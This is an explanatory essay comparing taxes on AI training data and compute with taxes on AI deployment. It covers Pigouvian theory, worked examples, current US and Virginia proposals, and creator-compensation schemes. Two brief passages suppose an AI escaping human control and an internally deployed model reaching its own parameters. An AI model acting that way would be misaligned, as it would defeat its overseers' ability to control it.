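# Taxing AI risk: levies on data and compute compared with levies on deployment

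## What a corrective levy is and where it could attach to AI

A corrective levy on AI is a charge meant to make the companies that build or supply AI systems pay for the harm those systems do to other people. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for such charges in 1920. Carbon taxes are a familiar example. Governments could collect the levy on inputs or on deployment. An input levy falls on the data or computing power ("compute") used to build and run AI. A deployment levy falls on AI services supplied to users, based on revenue or units of use. The two reach different conduct because a company can build a very capable model without selling anything, or sell a great deal of AI without ever having built a model.

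### External harm and a levy that matches it

An external harm is one that an activity does to people who have no part in the decision and are not compensated. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) recounts that one of Pigou's own examples was industrial smoke. The factory owner pays for coal and labor but not for the harm the smoke does to the neighbors, and so makes more smoke than someone who had to pay for that harm too.

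In the textbook account, the levy should equal the marginal external harm, meaning the extra harm to others from one more unit of the activity. To illustrate the general pattern with invented figures, suppose a company can run up to five batches of AI-generated sales calls. The first batch earns it $10,000 after expenses, and each later batch earns $2,000 less than the one before, because the company calls its best prospects first. Each batch also does $5,000 of harm, in nuisance and lost time, to people who never asked for a call.

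| Levy per batch | Batches run | Company's gain before levy | Harm to others | Gain minus harm | Revenue from levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | $30,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| $1,000 | 5 | $30,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $5,000 | 3 | $24,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| $9,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 |

With a $5,000 levy, the company drops its last two batches, which would have earned $4,000 and $2,000 but done more harm than they earned. With a $9,000 levy, it also drops batches that were worth more than the harm they did, and society ends up no better off than with no levy.

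The $1,000 levy shows that raising revenue and correcting harm are separate purposes, though the debate over AI taxes keeps mixing them. The levy collects $5,000 and changes nobody's behavior, which is close to ideal for a finance ministry but fails completely as a correction, since all the harm remains. A corrective levy that led companies to eliminate a harm would succeed even though it brought in nothing. Faivre and Cen list correcting harmful activity, redistributing AI's costs and gains, and paying for regulators as distinct reasons to tax AI. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) likewise treats addressing specific harms and sharing the gains as separate uses of the taxing power. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the debate jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers had said what they wanted to accomplish.

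A levy also needs a tax base, the quantity on which the government charges it. In the example, the base is batches of calls. Governments can rarely measure harm directly, so they usually tax a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm. A proxy works poorly when it doesn't closely match the harm. If half the batches went to customers who welcomed the call, a flat charge per batch would be too high for those batches and too low for the rest.

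The incidence of a levy is who bears its cost after prices and wages adjust, regardless of who is legally liable. The calling company might recover the levy from its clients. Faivre and Cen point out that passing on the cost can be part of how a corrective levy works, since a higher price reduces demand for the harmful activity.

### Societal and catastrophic harm

AI can cause two kinds of external harm. Societal harm is frequent and diffuse, and includes fraud, misinformation and lost privacy. Catastrophic harm is rare, irreversible and spread over everyone. Examples would be an engineered pandemic that someone started with a model's help, or an AI system that escaped human control.

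Societal harm is external because its victims are not party to the sale. When a criminal buys a voice-cloning service, for example, the pensioner who loses their savings to a cloned voice has no say in the price. Most such losses are too small, or too hard to trace to a particular developer, to be worth a lawsuit.

Not every bad effect of AI qualifies, though. A customer who pays for poor answers bears the loss and can switch to another supplier. Lost jobs are a harder case. A worker replaced by AI loses wages, but the employer and its customers gain from lower costs, and economists ordinarily regard such a shift as part of competition. Faivre and Cen nonetheless include labor displacement in their survey of AI's externalities, citing Falk and Tsoukalas's argument that layoffs also reduce demand for other firms' products, a loss that the firm making the layoffs ignores. Most of the 2026 legislation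 is about jobs, so how much of it counts as corrective depends on whether that argument holds.

For catastrophic harm, the levy has to be based on probabilities. Suppose one more training run of a certain kind adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage. The marginal expected harm, which is the extra harm weighted by its probability, is then $10 million, and a levy of $10 million on each such run would match it. The developer's staff and shareholders share this risk, but if the harm would fall on eight billion people, a company's 5,000 employees are less than a millionth of those exposed. The prospect of lawsuits does not make the developer account for the rest of the harm, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and courts may no longer function after a bad enough event.

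Catastrophic risk is clearly an external harm, and it is also the harm for which the right tax rate is hardest to find. Police reports and bank records give a rough picture of fraud, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their probability. Faivre and Cen note that the economic literature expects corrective taxes to work badly when social costs are difficult to estimate, or when the state cannot vary the charge with everything that affects expected harm. Catastrophic risk from AI seems to meet both conditions. Faivre and Cen also suggest that privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates for taxation because they are violations of rights.

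### From data to user

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) gives the fullest list of places to collect a levy. The paper, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, describes 34 options that apply at nearly every stage of the AI supply chain.

The chain begins with data. Faivre and Cen report that developers trained GPT-3 on about 240 billion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A token is the unit of text or other content that a model reads or produces, often a word or part of one. A government could charge for each training sample that came from people rather than another model. Ramzanali lists a data tax, a surveillance data tax and a data broker tax, which model makers, platforms and brokers would pay.

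A levy could also attach to chips, through a tax on computer equipment or a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Such a charge applies once, before the chip is used, so it is the same whether the chip will be used for a frontier model or for weather forecasting.

The chips sit in data centers, which use electricity and often water. Ten of Ramzanali's options apply at this stage, including taxes on a center's electricity, emissions and gross receipts, and a tax on cloud computing (renting out compute).

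Training is the stage at which a developer turns data and compute into a model. A government could count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run and charge for them. Ramzanali's list includes no tax on training compute itself. The closest entries are taxes on chips, cloud rental and electricity, and these would also fall on everything else a data center does.

A token tax would apply at inference, when the finished model is run after training. Governments can also tax sales to users through an AI revenue tax, a digital services tax or an ordinary sales tax. Some uses involve no sale, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer, and developers also use their own models internally. Ramzanali's four automation taxes apply later still, when an employer replaces or lays off workers.

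### Four bases that are easy to confuse

People use "compute tax" and "token tax" loosely, which causes confusion. A levy on training compute covers only the operations that build a model, while a levy on all compute also covers the operations that run it. As a rule of thumb, training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of data, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token it processes. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) to build. Running it would take the same number again by the time it had processed 45 trillion tokens. A levy on all compute would keep raising revenue for as long as people used the model, and for a popular product most of the revenue would eventually come from use. It would still be an input levy,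 because the government would be charging for the machines' work and not for the service that the customer receives.

Tokens measure how much a model reads and writes, regardless of the compute required. A flat charge per token would therefore treat a model with 100 billion parameters the same as one with one billion, although as a rule of thumb the larger model uses a hundred times as much compute per token. Tokens are also hard to define. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, questions how anyone would identify a single token.

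Finally, revenue is money received. A free chatbot processes tokens but may earn nothing. Internal use consumes compute and tokens without producing a sale. A laboratory that gives away an open-weight model uses compute for training but may process no tokens and earn no revenue. A company that downloads the model may process tokens and earn revenue without using any training compute.

The form of the rate can make these distinctions even less clear. A government can charge a fixed sum per token or a percentage of the token's value. If the price of tokens halves, a percentage tax on each token also halves, even if a token can do as much harm as before. A percentage tax therefore behaves much like a revenue tax.

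### What lawmakers have proposed and enacted

The best-known token tax is a percentage tax. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in August 2026 as H.R. 10044. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, a company would owe either 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed or 3% of what it received for AI services together with certain dealings with related companies, whichever is larger. The token figure would determine the tax only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the transactions. In the interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar explains the double test as a guard against companies that might redefine the token to escape the tax. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill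 To Protect Workers* (2026), a company deploying an open-weight model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs.

Both rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%, and all the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration that funds jobs. A developer that released a model twice as likely to cause a catastrophe would pay the same rate, but a recession that had nothing to do with AI would raise it. The bill does have a corrective side, since Casar's office argues that the tax would help cancel out the tax break companies now get when they automate a job, but the harm it addresses is unemployment.

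In a May 2026 op-ed, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts calls for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, with larger centers paying more (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, *Warren for TIME*, 2026). The op-ed gives no rate. Warren also proposes a wealth tax and higher corporate taxes, and would spend the money on health care, education and a jobs guarantee. She mentions worst-case harms such as cyberattacks, but would address them through regulation.

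Other federal plans follow the same pattern:

- Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon released draft text in October for an excise tax on data center operators. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) gives worker assistance as its purpose. Warren cosponsors Wyden's companion bill on unemployment insurance, which is separate from the tax.
- Representative Andrea Salinas, also of Oregon, would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour at data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports her projection of $1.76 billion a year, which could go to public lands, affordable housing and the cleanup of hazardous waste.
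- Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their stock. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* quotes his reason, that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and its wealth should benefit humanity.

None of these is law. Casar's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), went to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. Like every pending bill, it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The next Congress would be friendlier to it, since Democrats won both houses in November. Faivre and Cen add that a tax bill can avoid a filibuster and pass the Senate by simple majority through budget reconciliation. Londono (2026), in *The New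 Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, observes that any AI legislation must still survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. Republicans in Congress disagree about taxing AI. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds warns that a tax would push AI development abroad, while Senator Josh Hawley calls the effort to tax the companies "not bad."

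Virginia has gone further than Congress by taxing the electricity that data centers use. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) calls the tax the first of its kind. It took effect on July 1, 2026 and runs for two years. Operators pay 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour, including electricity they generate themselves (Virginia General Assembly, *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). A center drawing a steady 100 megawatts would owe about $9.6 million a year, whether its servers trained a frontier model or stored photographs.

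Governor Abigail Spanberger said Virginia's energy tax on data centers would make the industry pay its fair share and keep it from driving up costs for Virginia families, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). The second aim concerns a cost to outsiders, but the tax is structured as a budget measure. The state keeps at most $600 million a year, which it reaches at roughly 55 billion kilowatt-hours, and refunds the excess to operators in proportion to what they paid. Once statewide consumption passes that point, further use brings in no more money but still strains the grid. Virginia also continues to subsidize purchases of data center equipment by exempting them from sales tax.

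No measure described here, enacted or proposed, prices the risk of catastrophe. Ramzanali's stated aims for AI taxes include making data centers bear the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking concentrated power. Some of the 34 options, such as the tax on data center emissions, are plainly corrective, but none uses a model's dangerous capabilities or expected harm as the tax base. Casar and Sanders, who have each proposed an AI tax, chose a different tool for extreme risk. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that in September they proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

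## The case for charging compute and data

None of the federal proposals would charge a developer specifically for training a model. People whose main worry is catastrophe consider this a serious omission. Most uses of a model are harmless and useful, such as asking for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. They see the danger in the earlier decision to build a model more capable than any existing one. A levy on use would tax the harmless requests without taxing that decision.

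Faivre and Cen also note that a tax on tokens or API calls (the requests that other companies' software sends to a hosted model) covers running models but misses most of the work of producing them. They would place the charge near the user when harm grows with use, and on production when production itself causes harm that is hard to undo. Their example of irreversible harm is a publicly available frontier model without safeguards.

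*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why rules on deployment alone would miss the worst risks. One copy of a model needs little compute to run, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and criminals or foreign states may steal a model that its developer never released. Even a small deployment could do great damage, since a single user could obtain the design for a pathogen and pass it on. Internal use may be riskier still, because a model inside its developer's network may be able to reach private code and its own parameters. The paper is about regulation, but the same reasoning applies to taxes, because a thief would not file a tax return and internal use produces no sale to tax.

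A flat charge per call could even push developers toward larger models. Suppose a programmer can solve a problem with one call to a very large model, or with twenty calls to a small one that checks and revises its own work. A levy of ten cents per call adds ten cents to the cost of the first method and $2 to the cost of the second. This gives the programmer a reason to prefer the large model, and developers a reason to build it. The argument doesn't apply to a percentage tax like Casar's, which leaves the relative cost of the two methods unchanged.

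### Why compute suits a tax office

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than AI's other inputs because of four properties. The ratings below are theirs, and the second column shows how a tax office could use each property.

| Property | Use to a tax office | Compute | Data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Finding who owes the levy | High | Low | Low |
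| Excludability | Cutting off those who don't pay | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | Working out the bill | High | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | Collecting from a few companies | High | Low | High |

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center, which is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in 2023 had more than 100 megawatts of capacity, the size class likely used for GPT-4. A cloud company can disconnect a customer, and a chip busy with one customer's work can't do another's. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. If they taxed hardware, they could collect the tax from just a few companies. In 2024, TSMC in Taiwan made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands could supply. Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics processors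 that went into data centers that year.

Some of this has changed since 2024. Google now supplies its own AI chips to other developers, and AMD has won large orders, so Nvidia is less dominant. But TSMC makes those chips too, so manufacturing is still concentrated even though design is less so. Data centers have become easier to find because companies now build campuses that draw a gigawatt or more.

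Training has become harder to define. Developers now spend a good deal of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training process reinforces the successful ones. Making those attempts is inference, in the sense that the model is running, but its purpose is to improve the model. A law that charged for "training" without mentioning this inference would leave out much of what developers now do to improve their models.

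### A threshold for training

A levy aimed at catastrophic risk would probably exempt small training runs. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from any controls. The tax office could exempt small runs by counting the operations in each run, subtracting an allowance, and charging for the rest. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators already presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, so large developers already have to estimate how many operations they use.

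The table compares such a levy with two broader ones, using an allowance of 10²⁵ operations and an invented rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. The sizes given for each activity are rounded and illustrative.

| Activity | Operations | Levy on training above the threshold | Levy on all training | Levy on all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small medical-imaging model | 10²⁰ | $0 | $100 | $100 |
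| Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁴ | $0 | $9 million | $9 million |
| Training a frontier model | 10²⁶ | $90 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Forecasting the weather for a year | 10²³ | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Answering a popular chatbot's users for a year | 3 × 10²⁶ | $0 | $0 | $300 million |

Only frontier developers would pay a levy on computing above a threshold, while a levy on all computing would also apply to other users, such as weather services. Charging for chip-hours would have much the same effect as charging for all operations, except that developers could reduce their bills by buying faster chips.

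Governments could also tax each chip when someone buys it, which would be simpler because there are fewer sales than hours of use. But the charge would be the same however the chip was used. A $5,000 tax on a chip that works for 40,000 hours comes to 12.5 cents an hour, and the developer can't recover any of it by leaving the chip idle. The tax would slow the buildup of computing capacity, but it would affect what developers train only indirectly, by making chips scarcer.

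The allowance should apply to every run, so that larger runs are taxed only on the compute above it. If exceeding the allowance made the whole run taxable, the first operation over 10²⁵ would trigger a $10 million tax at the table's rate, and many developers would stop just short. Faivre and Cen call thresholds based on compute or parameter counts brittle for this kind of reason, and expect companies to restructure around them. An allowance removes the sudden jump in tax, but developers would still have an incentive to keep their runs small.

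The count also has to accumulate across a model's training runs. Otherwise a developer could split one run of 10²⁶ operations into ten runs of 10²⁵ and owe nothing. But a company that adapts someone else's frontier model would then start above the threshold and owe the levy from its first operation. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on every form of training could lead such companies to use models off the shelf, even where adapting them would be better. At the table's rate, a company that used 10²² operations to adapt a model would owe $10,000, which few companies would notice. A rate ten or a hundred times higher, meant to stop frontier runs, would make the problem much more serious.

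Another question is whether the threshold should move. The first developer to reach a new level of capability arguably adds more risk than the tenth, because after the first the world already has such a model. That favors tying the threshold to the state of the art, perhaps at 30% of the size of the largest existing model, so that developers who merely catch up pay nothing. But training also grows more efficient. Gordon and Patel note that this shrinks the base of a tax on training compute. It also lets a developer reach last year's capability with fewer operations, so a threshold that rose with the largest model could end up exempting models more dangerous than those it once covered. Even an advocate who accepts operations as a proxy for danger would have to revise the threshold often.

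### Compute as a brake on automation

Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, defends a compute tax for a different reason. In May 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026).

The argument for slowing automation is older than the current proposals. Dartmouth's *Study: Slowing Down Automation May Have Economic Benefits* (2022) reports that economists at Dartmouth and MIT concluded that automation was moving too fast and should be slowed by half. Firms consider how automation will benefit their shareholders, but not necessarily how it will affect workers who may run short of money while they retrain. One of the economists, Nathan Zorzi, said the government should tax automation to slow its adoption while workers retrain. This argument would justify a tax only during that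 adjustment.

The natural base for such a tax is automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a corrective levy on each task that a firm automates. In the model, the loss to society grows with the square of the gap between what firms pay to automate and what automation really costs. Closing half the gap therefore removes three-quarters of the loss, so even a rate well below the ideal removes much of it. The government would have to observe how much each firm automates, which is difficult, but the paper suggests that records of AI purchases may make this easier.

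For now, a tax on compute is a possible substitute for a tax on automated tasks, because compute is much easier to meter than the number of tasks a firm has handed to machines. It is a rough substitute, though, because it would also slow other uses of AI. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, told the *Journal* that AI already helps with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS, and a general tax on computing power would fall on those uses too. The arithmetic in *The AI Layoff Trap* leaves room for error, but it applies to a tax on automated tasks and doesn't show that a tax on all computing would be worth having. Other economists object to taxing a productive input at all, as Albrecht (2026) does in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, and ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) predicts that investment would go abroad.

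To serve Johnson's purpose, a tax would have to cover inference as well as training, because employers replace workers by running models. A levy on frontier training alone would affect automation only later and indirectly, by delaying better models. The two main groups advocating input levies therefore need different taxes, even when both call them compute taxes.

Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, question whether lawmakers know enough to choose between slowing AI and speeding it up. Even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. A tax that slows AI may help workers if AI replaces them, but it holds down the value of their work if AI makes them more productive. Choi and Connell extend a standard model of automation and conclude that any fixed policy is too fragile. Their conclusion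 is a stronger objection to a permanent rate than to Johnson's lever, which a government could in principle adjust as evidence came in.

Some supporters of a compute tax want it mainly for revenue. Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026), a blog post responding to Albrecht, accepts that the tax is inefficient but defends it as insurance. If AI displaced workers suddenly, revenue from taxes on wages would fall just as welfare spending rose, and a government could face a debt crisis. The post proposes a temporary tax on AI chips only if a trillion-dollar gap remains after a 30% value-added tax, a 2% tax on land values and a 35% corporate rate. It treats slower adoption of robots as a minor benefit, and argues that relocation matters less when the tax is temporary because data centers take years to move. Like the case for a training levy, this argument relies on the idea that avoiding ruin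 can matter more than efficiency.

### A tax on training data

Data is the other input that a government could charge for. A proposal written for an AI governance hackathon, soon after GPT-4 appeared, sets out a data tax meant to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most things that people can. A flat fee per byte would miss that target. A researcher who counted the commonest words on the internet would owe a fortune, as would a genetics laboratory, although neither is building anything like AGI. The proposal therefore multiplies the amount of data by the size of the model:

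Φ(P, D) = max[f₁(P) · f₂(D) · γ − c, 0]

P is the number of parameters and D is the size of the dataset in bytes. The functions f₁ and f₂ determine how fast the fee grows with each, and the proposal uses the simplest choice, f₁(P) = P and f₂(D) = D. The factor γ converts the result into money and depends on the type of data, because an image takes up far more bytes than a sentence. No fee is due if it would come to less than the threshold c.

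Anyone who trains a model further owes the difference between the fee for all the data it has now seen and the fee for the data it had seen before:

Tax = Φ(P, D after) − Φ(P, D before)

The subtraction keeps developers from reducing the levy by splitting a dataset. Suppose the threshold is worth $100 million and a developer divides a $1 billion dataset into ten equal parts. The first part is free and each of the other nine costs $100 million, for a total of $900 million, the same as for a single run.

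The proposal gives an example with no threshold. It assumes that ChatGPT has 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. It then sets the rate γ so that the tax on ChatGPT would be $1 billion, or 200 times the cost of the training run. At the same rate, the tax on a skin-cancer classifier with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents. The difference is so large because the tax is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, and ChatGPT has far more of both.

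That product also roughly measures training compute, which grows with parameters multiplied by tokens. With linear functions, the proposed data tax is therefore close to a training-compute tax. The main differences are that γ can vary with the type of data, and that a second pass over the same text adds operations but no new bytes.

The argument for a linear tax is that officials may not know the size at which models become dangerous. Some advocates of a training levy would prefer the rate to climb with size, so that it falls most heavily on the largest models, but a steep rate is better only if officials know where the danger begins. Suppose they set a prohibitive charge of $1 trillion at the size they believe is dangerous, and someone then finds a way to reach the same capability with half the parameters. Under a linear tax, the charge falls to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive.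 Under a steeply rising tax, it might fall to $1 million, making the dangerous model affordable.

#### Why data is harder to tax

Data can be copied without being used up, whereas chips wear out and can do only one job at a time. Ten developers can train on the same archive, and removing the original from a website doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem." A tax office has no delivery to record or meter to read, and it can't reliably work out from a finished model exactly what data went into it. The hackathon proposal would require developers to label each model with the volume and type of its training data, and would check the labels against activity logs from the chips. Enforcing the data tax would therefore depend on how easily compute can be monitored.

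Even if developers kept honest records, the amount of data to tax would be open to dispute. The proposal's example is based on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, and uses 45 terabytes, which seems to be the size of the raw text before OpenAI filtered it. Faivre and Cen put GPT-3's training data at about 240 billion tokens, or roughly one terabyte at a typical four bytes per token. At the proposal's rate, the bill for the filtered text would be about $21 million instead of $1 billion.

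Faivre and Cen suggest leaving synthetic data, which models generate themselves, untaxed. This makes sense if the aim is to discourage companies from taking people's work without payment. It makes much less sense if the aim is to slow dangerous models, since a developer could avoid the tax and still build a dangerous model by training on machine-written text. The line between synthetic and human-written data is also unclear, because a developer could have one model paraphrase a million books and train another on the paraphrases.

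Volume is also a poor measure of quality. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* that AI improves with more training data but also with particular high-quality examples, such as professional writing and photographs. A tax per byte is the same for spam as for a good textbook, so developers would throw out the spam first. This would cut their tax bills but do little to limit what their models can do.

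A data tax makes more sense when the harm comes from taking the data. Faivre and Cen would allow exemptions for companies that pay creators or publish their sources. They point out that a credit based on the total paid to creators would encourage a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of creators paid would encourage many small payments.

### Paying creators for training or for output

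Copyright lawyers have argued at length about whether to charge when a model is trained on people's work or when it produces something that competes with that work. Their main concern is compensation, so they care as much about who receives the money as about how developers respond.

Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam, favors a general levy on output, charged to companies that provide generative AI. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), he accepts that European law could also support a system of payment for training, but he sees legal and practical difficulties with it. The law generally allows companies to mine text and data unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse, and owners who refuse can then ask for payment.

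A European levy on training would put companies that train in Europe at a competitive disadvantage, because companies that train elsewhere could enter the European market without paying it. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, Senftleben argues that an output levy treats all providers in the EU alike, because each owes it once it offers its product there. The levy would apply to systems whose output can substitute for human work. His later article, *Win-Win* (2025), adds that payment on the output side would support the development of unbiased, high-quality models, since developers could train on a wide range of material while authors still received an income.

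The output levy has less support in existing copyright law. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that AI output infringes copyright only if it is substantially similar to protected parts of a particular work. Most output doesn't meet that test, although large models sometimes memorize and reproduce passages. A levy on all output would therefore charge for many images and texts that don't infringe copyright. To support the levy, Senftleben draws on an old idea called the paying public domain, under which people pay to exploit works that copyright no longer protects and the money goes to living artists.

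Christophe Geiger, a law professor at Luiss University in Rome, disagrees and favors a statutory right for authors to be paid for commercial AI training. In *Models for Author's Remuneration for GenAI uses* (2025), he observes that training may involve copying protected works, while the output often doesn't reuse their form. On that reasoning, training is the stage where the law has a basis for requiring payment. The amount would not depend on proving that a given picture resembles anyone's work. However, a European version of such a right would still have to deal with models trained abroad.

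Supporters of both kinds of levy can answer the objection that creators could simply negotiate licenses. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* warns that individual licensing may favor large rightsholders over small ones. A payment set by law, whether charged on compute and data or on deployment, could instead go to collecting societies, which would distribute it among authors. CEPA's *EU Copyright Needs Reform to Spur Fair AI* points to a similar European levy on phones, tablets and other devices that can copy protected works. It compensates authors for private copying without requiring proof that a particular phone copied a particular song.

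Creators don't all want the same remedy. In a reply to the European Commission published on urheber.info, creators' organizations say that the harm differs by sector and warn against a single response. They argue that illustrators and photographers are harmed both when developers copy whole images for training and when the models reproduce recognizable elements of an artist's work.

A government could also charge for a model's output and pay the owners of its training data according to how much their data contributed. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes sharing AI revenue among copyright owners according to how much each owner's data raised the probability that a model would generate what the user chose. It uses a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain. Suppose there are two owners, Ana and Ben, and a model's performance gets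 an invented score of 4 with only Ana's data, 2 with only Ben's, 8 with both and 0 with neither. Ana's data adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, an average of 5, while Ben's adds 2 or 4, an average of 3. Ana would therefore get five-eighths of the money. An exact calculation would be impractical with millions of owners because it would require comparing models trained on every combination of their work, so any real system would have to approximate.

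Paying for training data can also hurt creators' sales. Luo and colleagues model a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells the work of two creators and also sells images from an AI trained on that work. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough that she stays, because it would lose her data if she left. If it must share AI revenue with those who supply data, that share is enough to keep her. The platform then raises the price of human-made work and moves customers to the AI, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before, and the weaker creator sells nothing.

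Both creators still earn more with the payments than without them, and the total gain to everyone rises. However, customers lose, and so does the platform if it would have chosen not to pay. The payments could therefore count as a success if the policy is meant to raise creators' incomes, but not if it is meant to keep people drawing and taking photographs for customers. The result also depends on the creator being able to withdraw her data. A novelist can't threaten to do that if a developer has already copied her books from the web, so a levy that a collecting society paid out to novelists would not remove any protection they now have.

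## The case for charging deployment

A levy on training comes due before anyone knows what the model will do. Suppose two developers each use 10²⁶ operations to train a model. One model attracts few customers, and its developer withdraws it after a month. The other answers a billion requests a day, some of them from people writing scam emails. Both developers would owe the same amount under a levy on training compute. Under a levy on deployment, the first would owe almost nothing, and the second would owe more with each month that people used its model.

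A deployment levy suits frequent harms such as fraud better than a training levy does, because these harms occur only when someone runs the model. With a deployment levy, a government could also set a higher rate for voice cloning than for translation, for example, while a training levy has to set one charge for everything the model might later do. A deployment levy also covers models trained abroad, which is why Senftleben prefers to charge for output in copyright.

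Most advocates of deployment levies are thinking about revenue, though, and they argue against relying on existing taxes to raise it. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. A tax on sales or tokens brings in money from the first sale. Casar makes a similar point in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), an op-ed that preceded his bill, where he says that the tax would work even if employers fired workers before AI companies showed a profit. The revenue would also rise and fall with the job losses it is meant to address. In the press release from Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth says the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses turn out to be wrong.

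### Stocks, flows and the business exemption

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood make the most developed argument for taxing deployment. They ask how governments could raise money if AI took over most work. They leave aside taxes meant to correct harm, including existential risk, so their conclusions apply only to revenue.

About three-quarters of US federal revenue now comes from taxes on labor. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of everything the economy produces:

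(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much less people work when a tax cuts their take-home pay. If capital's share is 40% and ε is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of output. If capital's share rises to 90%, the ceiling falls below 10%, and a government that depends on taxing wages has to find something else to tax.

A tax on AI could fall on the stock of compute, meaning the chips and data centers that companies own, or on the flow of services that this equipment produces, such as answers and images. Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on the stock as a tax on capital, and a tax on services sold to consumers as a tax on consumption. They prefer the consumption tax because it doesn't discourage investment.

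Suppose someone can spend $100 today or invest it for 30 years at 10% a year. With a 25% sales tax, the $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. If invested, it grows to $1,745, which buys $1,396 worth of goods. Waiting multiplies what the money will buy by about 17, just as it would without the tax. If the 25% tax is instead on each year's return, the return falls to 7.5% and the $100 grows to only $875. Investors who expect a tax on returns will build fewer data centers.

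In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Brookings states that Anthropic had no input.) They would still consider a compute tax if governments couldn't raise enough from consumption. They also make an exception for rent, which is income above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. If a chip designer earns far more than that because it has few rivals, a government could tax the excess without reducing the supply of chips.

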